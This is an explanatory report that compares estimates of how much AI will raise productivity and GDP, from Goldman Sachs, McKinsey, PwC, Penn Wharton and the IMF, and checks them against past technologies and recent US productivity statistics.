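Adoption is the largest item in the table and accounts for about half of the gap in TFP. Goldman assumes firms will eventually automate all of the exposed work, while Acemoglu counts only what would pay for itself within ten years. Briggs accepted that much of this automation is not yet worth the cost and might not be in ten years either, so the two sides are partly estimating different things.

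The issue's introduction says that AI will raise productivity by 9% and GDP by 6.1% over the next decade. These figures are inconsistent, because a 9% rise in TFP would bring extra investment and so should raise GDP by more than 9%. The 9% assumes full adoption. The 6.1% comes from Goldman's autumn 2023 forecast, which allows for slow adoption and projects that AI will add 0.4 points to annual American growth by 2034. The 0.4 points is net of two offsets, which Briggs removed to get 6.1%: firms divert some investment from other technologies to AI, and productivity would have grown more slowly without AI. Acemoglu's GDP gain of 0.9% should therefore be compared with 6.1%, which is about seven times as much, rather than with 15%.

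Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* also forecasts that AI will add 0.3 points on average in other developed economies by 2034 and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones. In March 2026, the bank reported finding no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy. This is consistent with a forecast in which measurable effects begin in 2027, but it means that the 1.5 points still rest on ratings of tasks and studies of individual firms, without economy-wide evidence.

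### McKinsey: three ranges from one report

McKinsey's 2023 report, *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, contains several very different numbers. The best known is $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year. McKinsey's consultants listed 63 business uses of generative AI, such as answering customers or writing code, estimated what each would be worth if companies applied it worldwide, and added up the results. For example, if companies spent $400 billion a year on customer service and AI could save 30% of it, that use would add $120 billion to the total. *Economic Forecast*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, puts the total at roughly 2 to 4% of world GDP.

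This estimate is of value to businesses, which is not the same as GDP. If better marketing wins a customer from a competitor, one company gains what the other loses. The estimate is also of potential value, with no date by which companies would be using AI in all these ways.

McKinsey's larger range, $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year, covers all AI. Of this, $11.0 to $17.7 trillion comes from older machine learning and data analysis. The other $6.1 to $7.9 trillion comes from generative AI, and it exceeds the total for the 63 uses because it includes the time workers save on all their other tasks. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, sets the $17.1 to $25.6 trillion beside Goldman's 7%, which covers generative AI alone. Walsh also says that global GDP will "grow" by this amount annually. McKinsey means that each year's output would be that much higher than it would be without AI, not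 that output would rise by a further $17 trillion every year.

The third range is McKinsey's estimate that automation of all kinds could add 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040, of which generative AI accounts for only 0.1 to 0.6. The low end assumes slow adoption and the high end fast adoption, though Pictet's table reverses them. Allwork.Space's *McKinsey report forecasts trillions in global economic growth driven by generative AI* (2023) gives 0.2 to 3.3 points and credits the whole range to generative AI, which overstates its contribution at the high end at least fivefold. The range is wide because McKinsey is very unsure about timing. It expects half of today's work activities to be automated sometime between 2030 and 2060.

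### PwC's $15.7 trillion

In *Sizing the Prize*, published in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the accounting and consulting firm PwC projected that AI would make global GDP up to 14%, or $15.7 trillion, higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. PwC first estimated how AI would affect productivity and the quality of products, then put these effects into a general equilibrium model, which simulates how prices, wages and investment adjust across industries and countries until supply matches demand.

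Only $6.6 trillion of the total comes from higher productivity. The other $9.1 trillion comes from consumers buying more because AI makes products better and more personalized. This part is harder to compare with the other estimates, because greater demand doesn't by itself increase what an economy can produce. Real GDP rises only if people work or invest more, or if statisticians count the better quality as extra output.

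PwC's figure is not evidence about generative AI, because PwC had in mind technologies such as product recommendations and self-driving vehicles. The same is true of a 2018 simulation by the McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey's research arm, which found that AI could add $13 trillion, or about 16%, to global GDP by 2030. Pictet miscopies PwC's estimate of AI's effect on world GDP as 1.38%, a tenth of the published figure.

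### Penn Wharton: why the boost fades

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects the effect year by year. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) uses Acemoglu's formula and his 23% figure for adoption, but finds that 40% of the economy is exposed, compared with his 20%.

Both exposure figures come from the same ratings, which sort tasks by how much of each AI could do. The dispute is over tasks where AI could do 50 to 90% of the work, which the study behind the ratings scored at 0.5. Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do exactly half the work, which put these tasks just below the cut-off for exposure. Arnon counted them at 70%, which follows the original definition more closely, so Acemoglu's 20% is probably too low on this point.

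Multiplying 40% by 23% gives just under 10% of GDP. Arnon expects this share to grow to about 15% over two decades, as exposed industries expand and automation becomes cost-effective for more tasks. Arnon also expects the saving on labour to rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. Arnon bases the pace of adoption on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, which 40 to 50% of workers were using within a decade of their launch.

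| Year | Extra TFP growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 |
| 2027 | 0.09 |
| 2030 | 0.18 |
| 2032 (peak) | 0.2 |
| End of the 2030s | 0.1 |
| After adoption is complete | just under 0.04 |

The boost fades because each task can switch to AI only once. A law firm that starts drafting contracts with AI cuts its costs that year, and they stay lower, but they don't fall again unless the tool improves. As firms run out of tasks to switch, growth returns to nearly its old rate, while output stays higher. The small lasting effect on growth comes from AI shifting the economy towards industries whose productivity was already growing faster. Arnon expects TFP and GDP to be 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075.

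Two choices make these figures low. Arnon assumes that GDP rises by the same percentage as TFP, which leaves out capital deepening. With Acemoglu's conversion, a TFP gain of 1.5% would raise GDP by about 2.6%. Arnon also assumes that savings rise slowly from 25% to 40%, but at the pace Merali measured, they would reach 40% in about three years. Arnon leaves out new products and faster research as well, and warns that better data could change the results significantly.

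The US Congressional Budget Office is similarly cautious. Its February 2026 outlook adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth because of AI, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, by OECD economists (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), puts the figure at 0.3 to 0.7 points.

### The IMF: why rich countries gain more

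Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, that AI will raise global GDP by 1.3% to nearly 4% over ten years. The underlying gain in total factor productivity is 0.8 to 2.4%. The estimated gain is largest for the United States, at 1.9% in the low scenario and 5.6% in the high one.

In the model, a country's gains depend on its exposure to AI, its preparedness (digital infrastructure, skills and institutions) and its access to chips, data and data centres. A country short of one of these gets less benefit from the others. Up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, where more people work in farming and other manual jobs. China comes out near the middle because it is well prepared but has a lot of manufacturing, which is less exposed than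 services.

Cerutti and colleagues, who describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts, find that advanced economies gain up to twice as much from AI as low-income countries. If poorer countries have limited access to the technology, the American gain is more than three times theirs. Better preparation narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because preparation can't quickly change the kind of work people do. The model leaves out unemployment and the difficulty of reorganising firms around AI.

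The IMF published a different figure in the same month. Cyprus Mail's *AI economic gains likely to outweigh emissions cost, says IMF* (2025) reports a boost to global GDP of 0.5 percentage points a year, based on a study of AI's energy use between 2025 and 2030. Spread over ten years, the working paper's range is about 0.1 to 0.4 points a year, so the energy study's figure is only slightly above the top of that range.

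The newer note by Barhoumi and colleagues, from April 2026, describes two five-year scenarios in which AI's capabilities advance rapidly. In one, regulation, infrastructure and the habits of organisations slow adoption. In the other, AI spreads quickly through services and industry, and more workers lose their jobs early on. Advanced economies are again better placed to benefit in both scenarios.

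### The figures in common units

The table converts each estimate into extra GDP growth per year where possible. McKinsey's growth range is for productivity, so it matches GDP growth only if total hours worked stay the same. Its dollar ranges can't be converted into annual growth because they measure value to businesses and have no date.

| Estimate | Economy and period | Total gain in GDP | Points a year | Type of figure |
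|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, full adoption | US, ten years from when half of businesses use AI | 15% | 1.4 | Potential, generative AI |
| Goldman Sachs, global | World, ten years | 7% | 0.7 (Goldman gives 1.4 for productivity) | Potential, generative AI |
| Goldman Sachs, forecast | US, to 2034 | 6.1% | 0.6 | Forecast, generative AI |
| McKinsey, $2.6–4.4 trillion | World, no date | Not a GDP figure | Not convertible | Potential, generative AI |
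| McKinsey, $17.1–25.6 trillion | World, no date | Not a GDP figure | Not convertible | Potential, all AI |
| McKinsey, growth range | World, to 2040 | Not given | 0.5–3.4 | Scenarios, all automation |
| PwC | World, 2017 to 2030 | Up to 14% | 1.0 | Projection, AI before ChatGPT |
| Penn Wharton | US, to 2035 | 1.5% | 0.15 | Projection, generative AI |
| IMF working paper | World, ten years | 1.3–4% | 0.1–0.4 | Scenarios, all AI |
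| IMF working paper | US, ten years | 1.9–5.6% | 0.2–0.5 | Scenarios, all AI |

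## Checking forecasts against past technologies and official statistics

Task ratings and short experiments can't show whether savings at work reach the whole economy. Two outside checks on the estimates are how much earlier technologies added to growth and whether official statistics already show an effect from AI.

### Steam, electricity and computers

Economists define a general-purpose technology as one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts compiled estimates of how much the three standard examples contributed to labour productivity growth.

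| Technology | Period | Contribution, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1919 | 0.40 |
| Electricity, US | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, US | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| Computing and communications, US | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| Computing and communications, US | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

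Steam began to have a noticeable effect on British growth about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Power companies began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but electricity's largest contribution to growth came four decades later. At first, factories used one big electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

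Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year from their task-based method, and they also make a forecast based on earlier technology waves. If AI matches the electricity wave of the 1920s in Europe, they expect it to add about 1.3 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. If it matches the American computing wave of the late 1990s and early 2000s, they expect it to add about 0.8 points, which is close to the rise in computing's contribution after 1995 in Crafts's figures.

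Both numbers come from a technology's best years. The gain would be closer to 0.4 points if the next decade of AI resembles American electricity before 1919, and almost nothing if it resembles early steam. Which decade is used for comparison therefore matters more than which technology, and the forecast assumes that AI is already past its slow stage.

Two cases are also a very small sample, and economists picked them knowing that they had succeeded. Nuclear power looked revolutionary in the 1950s too, but economists don't use it to forecast the effect of AI. Testing a technology against the definition before its effects are known partly addresses this problem. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI appears to have all three characteristics of a general-purpose technology. But the definition doesn't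 cover when the gains arrive.

AI could well have a shorter delay, because it runs on computers and networks that firms already own. Workers took it up within three years, whereas factories took decades to electrify. But signing up for a chatbot, like installing a first electric motor, is only an early step. Reorganising a firm around AI takes longer, and Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

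### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson suggest that these delays reflect how output is measured. A firm adopting a new technology has to train people and redesign its work, and statisticians mostly don't count the result as output.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves 3 of them to redesigning its work around AI, so output falls to 97 units. The redesign also produces know-how worth 3 units, but the statistics don't count it, so measured productivity falls by 3%. Once the redesign is finished, the 3 workers return to their old jobs and everyone produces 5% more than before, so output is 105. Measured productivity has risen by 8.2%, from 97 to 105, although the true improvement is 5%. The statistics understate growth at first and overstate it later, so measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve.

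Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the unmeasured investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above its official level by the end of 2017.

The J-curve can hide growth year after year, however, only if uncounted investment keeps rising. A firm that permanently keeps 3 workers on redesign has lower measured productivity but normal productivity growth. To hide 0.5 points of growth a year for three years, uncounted spending on AI would have to reach about 1.5% of GDP, or roughly $450 billion a year in the United States. Servers and purchased software aren't part of that spending, because GDP already counts them as investment.

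Weak productivity figures neither disprove nor support a coming boom. In the J-curve, productivity dips before it rises, but a technology that never paid off would cause the same early dip.

### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Brynjolfsson has made a public bet on productivity growth in the 2020s with Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who is sceptical of digital technology. According to McAfee (2026), *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if labour productivity in the American private nonfarm business sector grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year between the first quarter of 2020 and the last quarter of 2029, and the stake is $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (2025) that it is "more of a reputational bet".

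Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60%. He also argued that digital technologies have transformed life less than the inventions of 1870 to 1970 did. Brynjolfsson expected AI to affect almost every industry and speed up discovery, with a delay while firms reorganised. He also counted on advances in energy and medicine, and on the pandemic's boost to remote work and online services.

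Brynjolfsson is well ahead in his bet with Gordon. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity grew 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026. Including the third quarter, the total rise is about 15.5%. An average of 1.8% a year over ten years requires a total rise of 19.5%, so Brynjolfsson wins if productivity rises by more than roughly another 3.5% in the remaining three and a quarter years, or about 1.1% a year. For Gordon to win, growth would have to fall back to its pace in the 2010s, the slowest decade on record. On Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, 14 forecasters gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance, which looks low given his lead.

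A win for Brynjolfsson would be weak evidence that AI had raised productivity, however. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, so the bet's 1.8% threshold is high only compared with the 2010s. Gordon and Sayed (2024) argue that rehiring after unusually large layoffs in the 2008–09 recession held down growth in output per hour during that decade. Without this effect, they estimate, productivity would have grown by 1.9% a year, enough to win the bet.

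### US productivity since 2023

Labour productivity has grown faster in recent years than before the pandemic. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are from CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, and the other two are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Period | Labour productivity growth, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

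The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) puts productivity growth in the whole business sector at 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% during the computing boom of 1996 to 2004.

Headlines often give a much higher number for a single quarter. The 3.6% in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is an annualised rate, which is how much productivity would rise if it kept growing at that pace for a year. The actual rise in the quarter was about 0.9%. Productivity rose 2.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That was down from 2.2% in the previous quarter, because the new quarter replaced an even stronger one from 2025 in the comparison.

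Productivity figures for a single quarter have been misleading before. In 2021, Brynjolfsson and Georgios Petropoulos cited an annualised rise of 5.4% as a sign of a coming boom, but productivity fell the following year.

TFP is a better guide to technology than labour productivity, but it also rises when people work harder. The San Francisco Fed therefore publishes its quarterly TFP series in two versions, one of which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The adjustment tries to remove changes such as a restaurant serving twice as many people on a busy night with the same staff and methods.

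The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* gives the following figures for the four quarters to mid-2026, from which one can break down the rise in labour productivity:

- labour productivity: about +2.0%
- more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce: about +0.9 points
- more intensive use of labour and capital: about +1.5 points
- what is left, which includes better technology: about −0.4 points

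On this measure, none of the past year's gain came from better technology. But nobody observes effort directly, so the adjustment for it is an estimate, and the results vary widely. In the San Francisco Fed's earlier figures for 2023, annualised growth in the adjusted series went from −1.6% to +5.0% within three quarters. The past year's negative figure is therefore weak evidence that technology got worse, though it counts against a large improvement.

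The official annual TFP figures support the same conclusion. According to Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*, additional labour and capital accounted for a rising share of economic growth in 2025.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a long period of fast growth. With data to the end of 2025, the probability is 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on adjusted TFP. Labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP in the mid-1990s, before the boom of that period became obvious, and the model's results were also inconclusive when it was given data only up to 1997. The similarity suggests that a boom is possible now, but the comparison relies on a single past episode in which a boom did follow.

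### Whether AI explains the pickup

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that AI's effects were now visible in the data and that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while fourth-quarter GDP appeared to be growing at 3.7%. The same output with fewer workers means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% for the year, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He added that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

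Later data weakened this case. Nonfarm business output grew at a rate of only 1.3% in that quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1%. Productivity in the whole business sector grew 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas (2026) originally found no clear sign of AI in the aggregate figures, but changed position in March after the upward revisions. Imas reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, had also come to agree with Brynjolfsson. Furman calculated that productivity was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office forecast in January 2020. The gap is surprising, but it built up over six years, and generative AI was hardly in use for the first three.

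Timing is also the main objection in the Federal Reserve staff paper of November 2026. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that came before generative AI spread. They did most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. Even Rock, who expects Brynjolfsson to win the bet, told McAfee that the AI now reflected in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too young to show up in them. McAfee, Brynjolfsson and Rock founded a company that advises businesses on AI, so all three have a commercial interest in the subject.

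Comparing industries is a better test than using the national total. Syverson (2026) compares the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth with its use of AI, reasoning that AI should have raised growth most where firms use it most. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, group industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in highly exposed sectors such as information and finance, but this was also true before generative AI, and the trends have stayed fairly steady. If AI were already the main cause of the pickup in productivity growth, the gap between the sectors should have widened. Goldman Sachs also looked for an economy-wide relationship between AI and productivity in early 2026 and found none.

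The national accounts have no line for AI, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces America's GDP figures, has estimated its impact indirectly from data on each industry's output and inputs. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds in its main model that AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. This positive result is tentative, partly because the results are less robust under a different assumption about timing, and nobody yet knows which assumption is right. The paper also links AI to a shift towards younger workers, whereas Brynjolfsson's research finds that the youngest workers in exposed occupations have been hit hardest.

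Company executives report modest but not negligible gains. In the Atlanta Fed survey, Baslandze and colleagues questioned mostly chief financial officers and inferred AI's effect on labour productivity from their answers about revenue. According to Imas's summary, the gain in 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Executives expected these effects to roughly double in 2026.

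Even 0.4% in a single year is more than three times what Acemoglu's method implies for labour productivity, and it could account for about a fifth of the growth in 2025. However, the survey may overstate the gains, because executives were judging their own investments. They also said the gains came mainly from new products and from reaching customers, so some of the revenue may have come at the expense of rivals, as with McKinsey's estimate.

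Denmark has better records, but they measure pay and hours rather than productivity. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official data on 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects larger than 2% on pay or hours. Productivity could still have risen if employers kept the gains or workers used the saved time in other ways.

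### Data-centre spending and GDP

AI also adds to GDP through companies' spending on data centres, chips and software, whether or not it makes anyone more productive. A data centre counts towards GDP while it is being built, even if it later stands empty.

Much of the equipment in data centres is imported, and GDP includes only what a country produces itself. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $70 million of imports, so GDP rises by $30 million. Counting the full $100 million as growth gives a figure more than three times too high.

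Soto and colleagues make this correction for the United States. They add up the contributions to growth from software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtract the drag from net imports of computers and parts. They find a meaningful boost from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but its size varied widely. When imports jumped, they offset much of the investment. The estimate is rough because the categories include ordinary office computers and software, and because Soto and colleagues have to assume how much of the equipment is imported.

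Once a data centre is running, its servers add to capital deepening. The San Francisco Fed researchers think this may partly explain why labour productivity has recently grown faster than TFP. Strong GDP growth during an investment boom therefore doesn't test the forecasts by Acemoglu or by Aghion and Bunel, which are about savings from using AI.

### How large an effect the data could reveal

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.066 percentage points a year implies that productivity would be about 0.2% higher after three years, while Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points implies about 2%. Workers' reported time savings imply a gain of roughly 1.7% since ChatGPT's release, which is close to the higher figure.

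Routine revisions to the data are larger than 0.2%. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 from an average of 2.0% a year to 2.2%, which adds roughly 1% to the level of productivity after six years. By August, the average had fallen to 2.1%.

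Ordinary ups and downs in growth are a bigger problem. If growth in a typical year is about one point above or below its trend for reasons unrelated to AI, the error is about 0.6 points when averaged over three years and about 0.3 when averaged over ten. An effect usually has to be at least twice the error to count as statistically significant, so it would need to be about 1.2 points a year to be detectable after three years. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points a year would be barely detectable after ten years, and Acemoglu's estimate of 0.066 points would take about 900 years to detect.

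Even this assumes that economists know what growth would have been without AI. If the normal rate is 1.5%, the average over the business cycle before the pandemic, recent growth looks high and could include an AI effect of 0.6 percentage points or more. If the normal rate is 2.1%, the average since 1947, there is little extra growth to explain.

The data are more useful for ruling out very large effects. Business-sector productivity has grown about one percentage point a year faster since 2023 than it did from 2005 to 2022. If AI were already adding two points a year, growth from all other sources would have had to fall from about 1.5% a year to about 0.5%.
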